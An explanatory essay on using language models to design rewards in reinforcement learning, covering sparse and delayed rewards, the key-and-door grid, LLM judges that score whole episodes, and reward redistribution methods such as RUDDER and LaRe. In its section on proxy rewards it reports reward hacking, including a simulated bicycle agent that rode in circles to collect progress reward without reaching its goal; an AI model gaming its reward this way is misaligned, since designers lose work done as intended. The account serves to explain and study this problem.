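# Language models as reward designers in reinforcement learning: feedback once per episode and the assumption of fixed objectives

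## Reinforcement learning, rewards and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward, without anyone having to show it the right move. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned partly this way, and AI companies use the same family of methods to train chatbots.

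Somebody has to supply the reward. In Go this is easy, because the rules determine who won. No rule defines success at tidying a kitchen or driving considerately, so a person has to turn a loose idea of doing well into numbers. Small mistakes in those numbers can produce very odd behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have tried using large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, for part of this work.

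### A key, a door and a goal

The Farama Foundation, which maintains free software for reinforcement learning, documents a small test problem called *Door Key*. A wall divides a square grid in two. The learner and a key are on one side, a green goal square is on the other, and the only way through is a locked door. The instruction is "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Work on language models and rewards uses the same grid, for example *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026).

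The learner is called the agent. At each step it is in a state, which in this grid consists of the agent's position and direction, the key's location, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is locked. The agent then picks one of seven actions, five of which have an effect: turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up an object, and toggle whatever is in front (this opens the door if the agent has the key). The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may specify a fixed choice or a set of probabilities. An episode is one complete run, which in this grid ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

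After each action the agent receives a reward and moves to a new state. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. The state must therefore include everything relevant to the outcome of an action. If it omits whether the agent is carrying the key, for example, toggling the door will sometimes work and sometimes fail in what appears to be the same state.

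What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.99. An agent that reaches the goal on its 20th action has a return of 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83, while one that reaches it on its 60th has a return of about 0.55. If γ were 0.9, the faster agent's return would be only 0.14, so γ determines how much a distant success matters at the start of the episode. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the episodes that the policy would produce. The value of a state is the same average taken from that state onwards, so for a competent agent, standing at the door with the key has a higher value than standing there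 without it.

The Farama version gives a larger reward for finishing sooner. Success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) and failure earns 0. With a limit of 100 steps, arriving on step 20 earns 0.82 and arriving on step 60 earns 0.46.

### Sparse rewards and credit assignment

That reward is sparse, meaning the agent can receive a nonzero reward only at the end of an episode. According to the Farama Foundation, this is why the grid is difficult for classical algorithms. An agent that fetches the key, unlocks the door and then runs out of time scores 0, the same as an agent that spends the whole episode turning on the spot.

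*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a key-and-door task to distinguish two problems that arise here. The first is exploration, because the agent must succeed before it can learn from a success, and at the beginning it can only do so by completing the whole sequence by chance. The second is credit assignment, which begins once the data contains a successful episode and involves working out which of the agent's actions caused the outcome.

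Suppose the successful episode took 20 actions. Picking up the key on the sixth was essential, and a few of the turns were pointless, but the final reward is a single number that doesn't show which actions mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that most learning methods rely on recency, so they strengthen the last few steps before the goal most, even though the outcome was decided much earlier. The key is also useful only if the agent later goes to the door. A policy that picks up the key and wanders off gets no reward, so judged by reward alone, the pickup looks worthless. Their survey cites several studies in which widely used algorithms fail to learn reliably from a handful of isolated successes. It describes as an open question how high the success rate must be before a given method starts to converge on the best policy.

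The survey argues that sparse and delayed rewards are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. When a reward is delayed, the agent's actions may affect it all the time, but the effect shows up later. For example, a cleaning robot might get a grade each evening for the state of the floor, which depends on what the robot did hours earlier. A sparse reward stays the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases. The reward in the key-and-door grid is both sparse and delayed.

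An obvious remedy is to reward the agent along the way. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, built a dense version of the grid, in which most steps carry some reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picking up the key | +0.2 |
| Unlocking the door | +0.4 |
| Reaching the goal | +1 |
| Moving one square closer to the next target | +0.01 |
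| Moving one square away from it | −0.01 |

The next target is the key at first, then the door, then the goal, and the distance counts squares horizontally and vertically. The agent that unlocked the door and ran out of time now collects 0.6 for its two milestones, at the moments it reached them. Adding extra reward to a task's own reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping. Its drawback is that somebody has to know in advance that the key and the door are the right milestones, and has to pick the numbers. This takes a minute in a toy grid but can take weeks for a robot hand.

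### The reward and what the designer wanted

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual arrangement with shaping, in which the agent trains on R + F, the task's reward plus the extra term, while researchers judge the result on R alone. More generally, the reward the agent trains on is a proxy reward, because it stands in for what the designer wants. The task measure is the separate standard by which people finally judge the agent. In the dense grid, the proxy reward is everything in the table, and a sensible task measure is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal.

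Outside toy problems, even the task measure tends to be a simplification. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's real preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent always optimises an approximation of them. The designer must then choose, from the available reward functions, one that leads the trained agent to do well by the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), following earlier work, calls this the reward design problem. Because the choice is judged by the trained agent's behaviour, a reward that describes the goal perfectly can still be a bad choice if the agent never learns anything from it, as the sparse grid shows. A cruder reward with some well-placed hints may do better.

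Designers also tend to check a reward only against the situations they thought of. This is the central point of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which argues that a reward function is best read as evidence about what its designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. For example, the instruction for the key-and-door grid task in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* mentions a key and a door, but the test for success checks only whether the agent is standing on the goal square. This works while the wall is solid, because the agent cannot reach the goal without using both. If the wall had a gap, an agent could pass the test without touching the key. Whether that counts as a failure depends on why anyone wanted the door open, and the reward function contains no information about that.

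Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted. Bahrpeyma recounts the standard example, a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles. It earned reward on the part of each lap that went towards the goal and was not penalised for riding away, so it could keep collecting reward without arriving. The −0.01 in the grid's table prevents this particular trick, because a step towards the key and a step back add up to zero before discounting.

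*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that even when a flawed proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one, the policy that training finds may still be good.

### Where rewards came from before language models

The oldest method is to write the reward by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot, whose reward combines staying upright, moving forward and a penalty for effort. Each term is simple, but somebody has to balance them. If the penalty for effort is too heavy, the robot may do best by standing still. The only real way to test a set of weights is to train an agent with them and see how it behaves. Every guess therefore takes expert time and a training run, and a wrong guess can lead to reward hacking.

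Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, has a person perform the task and then infers a reward that would explain the performance. It needs a demonstrator who can do the task well, which rules out some tasks. Many different rewards also explain the same behaviour, and more demonstrations do not fully solve this problem. A recording of someone fetching the key, opening the door and walking to the green square fits a reward for reaching the square, but it fits a reward for opening doors and then standing in corners equally well. A common way to choose among such rewards, described by Yu and colleagues, is to assume that the demonstrator produces a run τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the run's total reward. This assumption allows for mistakes but makes them rarer the more reward they lose. The method then looks for the reward that makes the recorded runs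 most probable, which may be the wrong reward if the demonstrator does not behave as assumed.

People can also watch two short clips of the agent and say which is better. Researchers then train a reward model, a smaller network that predicts rewards, to give the preferred clip the higher total. Nobody needs to write a formula or be able to do the task, and companies came to use this method to tune chatbots to people's wishes. The work shifts to the people watching clips. Each choice provides at most one bit of information about a stretch of behaviour that may contain dozens of actions, and it doesn't show what the person liked. Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences still rely heavily on human input.

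### What a language model can supply

A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about keys and doors, and it can read the instruction. There are several ways to use the model to produce a reward.

- The model can act as a judge, reading a description of a whole episode and returning a score or a verdict. Kwon and colleagues did this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3, whose yes-or-no answer became the reward.
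- A judge can also work at a finer grain, scoring single steps or saying which of two states better fits the instruction, and its answers can serve as training data for a reward model.
- The model can estimate progress by giving each state a number, perhaps 0 at the start and 0.5 with the key in hand, so that the agent's reward is the change in that number from one step to the next.
- Finally, the model can write reward code, a reward function in the form of a program much like the table above, as the systems Eureka and Text2Reward do.

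Schoepp and colleagues find that rewards from language models, and from related models that also take in images, often match or beat those written by human experts. They warn that the results can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and that the models sometimes invent facts or leave out critical details.

Two limits recur in this work, late feedback and a fixed objective. A judge that scores a whole episode can do so only after the episode ends, so the agent gets one number for everything it did. Bahrpeyma observes that much research on reinforcement learning improves how the agent explores, plans or optimises but leaves the task's reward unchanged. The objective is usually fixed when language models are used, too. Someone writes the instruction once, before training starts, and every later reward is based on it, even if that person now wants something else.

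## A language model that scores whole episodes

According to a review, *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), Kwon, Xie and colleagues were the first to design rewards with a large language model, in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023). Their model gave feedback only after an episode ended, and the objective was fixed. They used a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to what language models can do today. But much newer models are still used in the same way, as judges that read an account of a finished episode and return a verdict.

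The paper's opening example is a salary negotiation. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want a stubborn agent to bargain for her, while a new hire who wants a good relationship with the company may prefer a versatile one. It isn't obvious how to write "versatile" as a formula, but most people could look at a negotiation and say whether the agent was versatile.

### From a prompt to a reward

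The prompt joins four pieces of text:

1. a description of the task, for example that Alice and Bob are dividing up some books, hats and balls;
2. the user's objective, given either as a few examples with verdicts or as a phrase such as "total welfare";
3. an account of what happened in the episode, which a small program writes out as text;
4. a question, such as whether Alice is a versatile negotiator.

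A second small program searches the model's answer for "Yes" or "No" and turns it into 1 or 0. The reward is therefore

r = g(LLM(task + objective + f(episode) + question))

where f is the program that writes the episode out and g is the one that reads the answer. Kwon and colleagues wrote both by hand for each task. The agent updates its policy using r, as it would with any other reward, then plays another episode, and the cycle repeats. If an answer in the negotiation task contained neither word, the authors skipped that episode.

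In Kwon and colleagues' illustration, the user gives an example in which Alice asks for a book and a hat, gets a counter-offer, and then asks for a book and a ball. The user judges this a yes because Alice made different proposals. Later, during training, Alice asks for a book and a hat, gets a counter-offer, and repeats the same request. GPT-3 answers "No", so Alice's reward for the episode is 0.

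A precise written rule for each objective served as the true reward in tests of the method. Labelling accuracy measured how often GPT-3's rewards matched the true reward, and agent accuracy measured how well the trained agent did by the same standard.

### Two games that last a single step

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but real people reject offers they find unfair, and they differ on which offers are unfair. The agent played the responder, and Kwon and colleagues tried five rules for when it should reject an offer: if it was under 30% of the money, under 60%, under $10, under $100, or anything except an even split.

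With ten labelled examples and no explanations, GPT-3 did about as well as a small neural network trained on the same ten. GPT-3 stayed accurate when given only one example and a short explanation, but the network, which could not read explanations, got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and the agents' accuracy by about 29.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the explanation in the prompt contained the rule, so GPT-3 did not have to work out a preference from a single case. In the prompt for the 30% line, Kwon and colleagues explain that the responder should reject $0.22 because it is less than $3, which is 30% of the $10 being split. Such an explanation is still useful, since a sentence is easier to write than a program. But someone who can't say where their line is would have to rely on the ten examples, and with those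 the small network was just as good.

The second experiment used no examples at all. In a matrix game, each of two players picks one of two actions, so there are four possible outcomes. The authors used four textbook games (Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and Prisoner's Dilemma) and four objectives with standard definitions. Total welfare means the largest sum of payoffs, and equality means equal payoffs. Rawlsian fairness means that the worse-off player gets as much as possible. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. For their version of Chicken, the correct answers are:

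| Outcome (payoffs) | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B (1, 3) | yes | no | no | yes |
| C (3, 1) | yes | no | no | yes |
| D (0, 0) | no | yes | no | no |

GPT-3 had to define the objective, reason step by step and list the outcomes that satisfied it. A single wrong outcome in the list meant a score of 0. Naming the objective raised labelling accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points over a prompt that only asked which options the players should select. When the payoffs were shuffled among the actions, so that the games no longer matched the textbook versions, the improvement shrank to 36 points. The paper suggests that GPT-3 may have seen the standard versions in its training data.

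The agents were more accurate than the labels. They were always right for total welfare and equality, and right 75% of the time for the other two objectives. An agent needs to find only one correct outcome, so a judge that labelled A as Pareto-optimal but missed B and C would still train an agent to choose correctly.

We can't learn much about scoring episodes from either game. In the matrix games, GPT-3 went through a list of four outcomes once rather than reading episodes, and the authors used its saved answers as rewards. They also collected its answers for the Ultimatum Game in batches to reduce the number of queries. More importantly, each game consists of one decision, so the reward immediately follows the only action that could have caused it.

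### Negotiations of up to 100 steps

In the third task, *DealOrNoDeal*, the agent, Alice, bargains with a fixed opponent, Bob, over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps. Each side has private values for the items, worth at most 10 points in total. They exchange simple moves such as "propose", "insist" and "agree" instead of free conversation, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing. Alice first learned to imitate human negotiators and then trained by reinforcement learning on 250 scenarios.

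GPT-3 saw three example negotiations for each style, with verdicts and short explanations. The styles came out visibly different:

| Style | True rule | Alice's points minus Bob's | Share of Alice's moves that were unique | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | +0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
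| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | +2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Keeps making the same proposal | +1.36 | 52% | 82% |

Kwon and colleagues report that agents trained on GPT-3's labels reached a mean accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for agents trained on the true reward and 0.33 for agents whose rewards came from a small network that had learned from the same three examples GPT-3 was given. The network would have needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3's labels.

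For the versatile style, the network's labels were about as accurate as GPT-3's, but the agent trained with the network did much worse. The network had learned to answer "no" 96% of the time, which was usually right because about 70% of the negotiations weren't versatile. But an agent can learn almost nothing from labels that are nearly always "no". Replacing GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2 had a similar effect. Labelling accuracy fell by 15 points, but agent accuracy fell by 49. In the Ultimatum Game, agents were about as accurate as the labels they trained on, but they were more accurate than their labels in the matrix games and much less accurate in these two cases.

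Changes to the prompt also lowered GPT-3's accuracy on the stubborn style, which started at 97%. Using synonyms for "stubborn", including the obscure "froward", lowered it to 91%, and using different example negotiations lowered it to 93%. Changing the explanations lowered it most, to an average of 79% across a set that included poor explanations and none at all. As in the Ultimatum Game, accuracy depends heavily on whether the user can explain what they want.

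The text that GPT-3 read ended with each player's points, so GPT-3 only had to compare two numbers to judge the "push-over" and "competitive" styles. "Versatile" and "stubborn" depend on the history of offers, so for those it had to check for repeated offers. A programmer could write any of these rules in a few lines of code, and the researchers had to do so to grade the results. The reason to use a language model is to handle preferences that nobody has turned into a rule, and only the pilot study tested those.

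For the pilot, ten people each chose a negotiating style. They could make up their own, and some asked for "polite", "considerate" or "ambitious". Each person looked through ten negotiations, picked three, and recorded whether Alice had shown the style and why. They then watched two agents in ten new negotiations, one trained on their answers and the other on the same answers with yes and no swapped, and rated how well each agent matched their style. The first agent averaged 3.72 out of 5 and the second 1.56.

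The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), so the answers clearly steered the agent. The comparison favored the method, though, because the second agent was trained to do the opposite of what the user wanted. There was no third agent that simply bargained competently, so we can't tell how much of the 3.72 such an agent would have earned anyway.

### What newer models changed

Researchers have since applied judges to much messier episodes. Smartphone agents, which tap through apps to carry out a request, are a popular case. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human labels on 296 such runs. The judge received the full history of screens and actions, and its verdicts matched the labels on about 90% of the English tasks and 89% of the Chinese ones. The project then used the judge's verdicts as the reward for training.

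Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, did a larger test on 931 runs across 68 apps. They tried six judge setups on five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. A simple judge that looked at a sample of screenshots matched or beat most of the elaborate ones. Before discussing their differences, pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average, about as often as the best judges agreed with the final labels.

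Wang and colleagues then trained the same phone agent with four sources of reward. One was a rule-based checker, a program that inspects the phone's state to see whether the task is done. The other three were versions of the simple judge.

| Source of the reward | Agreement with human labels | Trained agent's success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
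| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

On the easy tasks, agents trained on a judge's verdicts finished 9 to 15 points behind the one trained on the checker. In *DealOrNoDeal*, the gap between GPT-3's verdicts and the true reward was only 4 points. Reading a run through several phone apps is far harder than spotting a repeated offer, so the wider gap doesn't show that judges have got worse. The comparison also favours the checker, which graded the finished agents as well as training one of them. Even so, an agent trained by a judge that is right nine times out of ten can do considerably worse than one trained on the checker.

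Some older weaknesses are easy to fix. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) asked language models which of two complete runs through a grid was better, which required counting how often the agent had been on the goal square. Several open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did badly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1, which could write and run a few lines of Python to do the counting, got all 100 test pairs right.

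### Where the two limits enter

Kwon and colleagues list three limitations: their user study was small, the judge could only read text, and the rewards were always 0 or 1. They note elsewhere that designing the prompts takes some effort. The phone judges overcome the restriction to text by looking at screenshots. To make the rewards finer, Kwon and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that the language model assigns to its possible answers, so that a "yes" with a lower probability would earn a smaller reward. The agent would still get only one score, after the episode had ended, and that score would still follow instructions written before training. They don't list the timing of the score or the fixed instructions as limitations.

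The second part of the prompt fixes the objective, and the user writes it once, before training. If a user watches a half-trained Alice and realises that "stubborn" wasn't quite what they meant, the method has no step for incorporating that correction. The user would have to rewrite the prompt, and training would either continue under a different reward or start again.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) calls this kind of prompting a "one-way street" and presents a system meant to make it a conversation. The system shows the user a few runs and asks for an explanation of each. It then guesses which features of the behaviour matter to the user, suggests others to consider, and asks about the runs it is most uncertain about. An earlier account of the same work, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*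 (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), describes the results in more detail.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving "respectfully". Given only the user's first explanations, a judge modelled on the 2023 method matched the user's labels with a balanced accuracy of 59% (guessing would give 50%). Including the conversation raised this to 68%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and including the conversation raised accuracy from 53% to 65%.

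These scores are far below the 90% labelling accuracy in *DealOrNoDeal*, even though the basic method is the same. The tasks differ, and the 2025 paper used GPT-3.5, so a newer model might well do better. But I expect part of the gap to remain, because people's ideas of respect are less clear-cut than the 2023 rules.

In the 2024 paper's interviews, many participants began with a simple idea of respect, usually that the agent should stay in its own orchard, and revised it as they saw more examples and read the system's suggestions. Seven of the 21 went back to explain the first runs again. If a quarter of an hour of conversation can change what people ask for, a prompt written before they have seen any behaviour is likely to miss part of what they want. But the conversation still takes place before training, so the objective it produces is better but stays fixed. Blair and colleagues trained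 no agents, and they leave user feedback on an agent as it learns to future work.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) also assumes a fixed objective for each individual user. Each simulated preference has a written criterion that determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, for example that the agent must ask its question in Italian.

The feedback is delayed because the third part of the prompt is an account of the whole episode. Alice may make dozens of moves in a negotiation and gets a single score of 0 or 1 for all of them. The other two games last a single step, so *DealOrNoDeal* is the only one of the three experiments that tests delayed feedback. It is a fairly easy test, because Alice had already learned to bargain from human examples and did not have to find a deal by chance. The 4-point gap to the true reward measures only the effect of GPT-3's mistakes, not of the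 delay, because the true rules also apply to a finished negotiation.

The method doesn't require waiting until the end of an episode to question the language model. Kwon and colleagues define f as a program that turns states and actions into text, and note that the text can describe the final state, the final action, a whole run or anything else about the episode. One could therefore ask the model the same question after every offer. This would make little sense for some objectives, since one offer can't show whether Alice is stubborn, and nobody knows who got more points until there is a deal. It may work better for others. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trains agents for social conversation, has GPT-4o rate individual utterances because a single remark is only weakly related to how the conversation turns out.

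The judge's accuracy also depends on what it assesses. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) had the model Qwen3-235B assess 925 runs by an agent that plans which tools to use. Its verdicts matched human labels 65% of the time when it assessed the final answer and 75% when it assessed whether the tool use was complete.

The delay would remain if an exact formula replaced the language model as the scorer. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), an agent learns to sell by bargaining with a language model over contracts with seven to ten terms. A program computes the reward from the deal's value to the seller, with a fixed penalty if there is no deal. There is no judge to misread the negotiation, but the seller still receives no reward until it ends.

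## One score per episode: what the delay costs and how the score can be divided

A reward from a language model can arrive late for three reasons. A judge that reads whole episodes has to wait until the episode ends. Language models are also slower than simulators, so if the agent keeps training while it waits for labels, the labels describe how it used to behave. And when a language model writes reward code, we can't tell whether the code is good until an agent has trained on it.

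Labelling in parallel with training reduces the delay from slow labels, and faster simulators shorten the time it takes to evaluate reward code, but neither helps when one score covers a whole episode.

### What a late score costs

Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms behind most chatbot training, change the policy's parameters directly. After an episode with an above-average score they make every action in it a little more likely, and after a below-average score a little less likely. The change is proportional to

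g = (R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂|s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T|s_T)]

Here R is the episode's score, b is the average score, and each term in the brackets is the direction to move the parameters to make one action more likely in the state where it was taken. Every term is multiplied by the same R − b, whether or not its action affected the score.

A simplified case shows how much noise a single score per episode adds. Suppose an episode has T actions, each a coin flip between two options, and only one action affects the score. All the steps share a single parameter, and each action pushes it up or down by one unit. The decisive action always pushes it toward the better option. A high score makes a good choice more likely, and a low score makes a bad choice less likely, which also favors the good one. The other T − 1 actions push the parameter up or down at random, because they don't affect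 the score. The total is a signal of 1 plus noise with a variance of T − 1.

Averaging over N episodes leaves the signal at 1 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to √((T − 1)/N). To reduce the noise to half the signal, the learner needs 4(T − 1) episodes, which is 76 when T is 20 and 396 when T is 100. The number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to episode length. If the learner knew which action mattered, it could ignore the other pushes, and one episode would be enough.

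Real tasks are more complicated because several actions usually matter and they depend on each other. Sharing parameters across steps is realistic, though, since neural networks share nearly all of theirs. A policy with a separate parameter for every state would keep the noise out of the decisive state's parameter, but nothing it learned in one state would carry over to another.

Temporal-difference learning instead estimates the value of each state and moves that estimate towards the value of the next state, so the effect of the final score spreads backwards one state at a time. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) proposed a well-known remedy for late rewards, and a blog post by the same research group, ml-jku, calculates how quickly this effect shrinks. Each further step back multiplies it by αγ, where α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, a surprising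 score moves the value of the last state before the end by a tenth of the surprise, the one before that by about a hundredth, and the one ten steps before the end by about a ten-billionth. Later episodes add to these changes, but the values of early states still take a long time to reflect the score.

The longer version of the paper, *RUDDER* (2018), reports learning times on a small artificial task in which the researchers varied the delay. The times are measured in episodes and averaged over 100 trials. Monte Carlo learning averages the returns of complete episodes, and Q-learning is a temporal-difference method.

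| Delay in steps | Monte Carlo | Q-learning | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,921 | 66,141 | 3,520 |
| 20 | 22,911 | 171,572 | 3,814 |
| 35 | 50,464 | 383,422 | 3,850 |

When the delay grew 3.5 times, Monte Carlo learning took 4.6 times as long and Q-learning 5.8 times, while RUDDER's learning time hardly changed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. Q-learning slowed down much less than that here, though it was still the slowest of the three by a wide margin.

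Discounting makes the problem worse by shrinking the credit for early actions. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth only 0.37 now. A decisive action 100 steps before the end therefore gets about a third of the credit given to a pointless one just before the end.

All of this assumes that some episodes score better than others. An untrained agent may fail every time, in which case the judge returns only zeros, R − b is zero, and the policy doesn't change. If random behaviour solves the grid once in 5,000 episodes, the judge will read about 5,000 accounts before it has a success to reward.

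### Dividing the score

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call their remedy reward redistribution. Once the episode is over, the learner replaces the single reward R with a reward for each step, subject to one condition:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = R

Since every episode keeps its total, every policy keeps its average total and the ranking of policies stays the same. This is true even of a division that assigns the entire score to the first action, although an agent would learn very little from it. A useful division also credits each step for what it changed.

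Take the 20-action run through the key-and-door grid again, with a judge that returns 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the agent, as it currently behaves, has a 10% chance of success at the start, 40% once it has the key, and 80% once the door is open. Each step can then earn the change in that chance:

| Event | Chance of success afterwards | Agent reaches the goal | Agent opens the door, then runs out of time | Agent takes the key, then runs out of time |
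|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 10% | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Picks up the key | 40% | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Opens the door | 80% | +0.4 | +0.4 | – |
| Episode ends | 100% or 0% | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Total | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the successful run, the agent earns 0.3 when it picks up the key, 14 actions before it reaches the goal. In a failed run, it earns the same 0.3 but loses it at the end, when its chance of success drops to zero.

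Without the final deduction, the agent keeps the reward it received for the key, and its rewards no longer add up to the judge's score. The hand-written dense reward for the grid works this way, rewarding the agent for the key and the door whatever happens next. This is a new reward, not a division of the judge's score, and it can rank policies differently. Suppose one agent always fetches the key but never goes near the door, and another reaches the goal in 20% of episodes and ignores the key in the rest. The judge's average scores are 0 for the first agent and 0.2 for the second. Without the deductions, the averages are 0.4 and 0.28, so the first agent ranks higher. A new reward may still be useful, especially before the first success, when there is no score to divide, but it needs its own justification because the proof about redistribution doesn't cover it.

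The proof also assumes that γ is 1, but many learners discount future rewards. Suppose the agent picks up the key on action 6, opens the door on action 12, and then stands still until the time limit at step 100. The rewards still add up to 0, but the deduction of 0.8 comes so late that, with γ at 0.99, it lowers the discounted return by only 0.30. The discounted return of this failed episode is 0.45. An agent that fails this way every time would rank above one that completes the 20-action run in 40% of episodes and stands still in the rest, because the second agent's average discounted return is 0.40. With the judge's undivided score, the first agent would average 0 and the second 0.33.

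If the learner waits until the episode ends, a simple correction is to multiply the reward assigned to each step t by γ^(T − t), the extra discount it would have had at the end of the episode. The key in the successful run then earns 0.3 × 0.99¹⁴, or 0.26, and the discounted total matches that of the original score. Potential-based shaping, which gives the agent extra reward during the episode, instead builds the discount into each reward it adds.

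RUDDER has to learn the chances of success, so it trains an LSTM, a network with memory, on complete episodes to predict the final return at every step. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the ideal reward is the change in expected return, because the expected future reward is then zero and the agent can judge each action by its immediate reward. This ideal reward depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so in general it isn't Markov. It also depends on the policy. As the agent gets better at using the key, picking it up changes the expected return by a different amount, so RUDDER keeps updating how it divides the return during training.

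A network can predict an episode's score accurately and still divide it badly among the steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". If the agent is standing on the goal square, the network can predict success from that alone and give no credit for picking up the key the agent needed to get there. They counter this by feeding the network the differences between consecutive steps.

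*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) summarises the simpler methods that researchers tried next. One gives every step an equal share of the score. Another trains a network to assign a number to each state and action so that the numbers in an episode add up as closely as possible to its score. A third does the same with random samples of steps, which takes less computation.

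The fitted methods loosen RUDDER's condition, since their per-step rewards add up only approximately to the episode's score. They also give the same reward for picking up the key in a given state whether or not the agent later succeeds. In the key-and-door grid, a perfect fit would give 1 for stepping onto the goal and 0 for everything else, which is the original sparse reward.

### Letting a language model do the dividing

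RUDDER and its successors start with no information about keys. They have to learn from episodes and scores that keys matter, and episodes are scarce. A language model could supply that information from the beginning.

*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose the factors from which rewards are calculated. Its system, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and of the numbers that make up a state. GPT-4o writes several candidate programs that turn a state and action into a few factors relevant to performance, then combines them into an improved program. The system tests this program on random states and sends any error messages back to GPT-4o until the program works. A small network then learns to turn the factors into a reward for each step, so that the rewards in an episode add up to the episode's score as closely as possible. GPT-4o is used only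 before training starts, and it does not receive any episodes or assign any scores.

One of the tasks is to make a simulated humanoid stand up and keep its balance. GPT-4o's programs reduced the 376 numbers in the raw state to an average of between five and six factors, such as height, stability and safe control. These factors had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true reward at each step, compared with 0.20 for the raw numbers. In a chase between predators and prey, the factors' correlation was only 0.12. Without the error messages, only 40% of the programs for the humanoid ran, and none of the programs for a navigation task with six agents did.

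LaRe beat the earlier redistribution methods on all four simulated-robot tasks, and on some it also beat agents that received the true reward at every step. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors such as stability, which the benchmark's reward leaves out. Since they measured success by the benchmark's return, their explanation would mean that the learned reward was easier to learn from than the true reward it was meant to reproduce.

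However, Qu and colleagues tested LaRe on tasks that suit it. They took tasks that normally give a reward at every step and gave only the total at the end, so the score was a sum of per-step rewards, as LaRe assumes. A judge's verdict that Alice was stubborn in *DealOrNoDeal* isn't such a sum, because one repeated offer may decide it and the next ten may add nothing.

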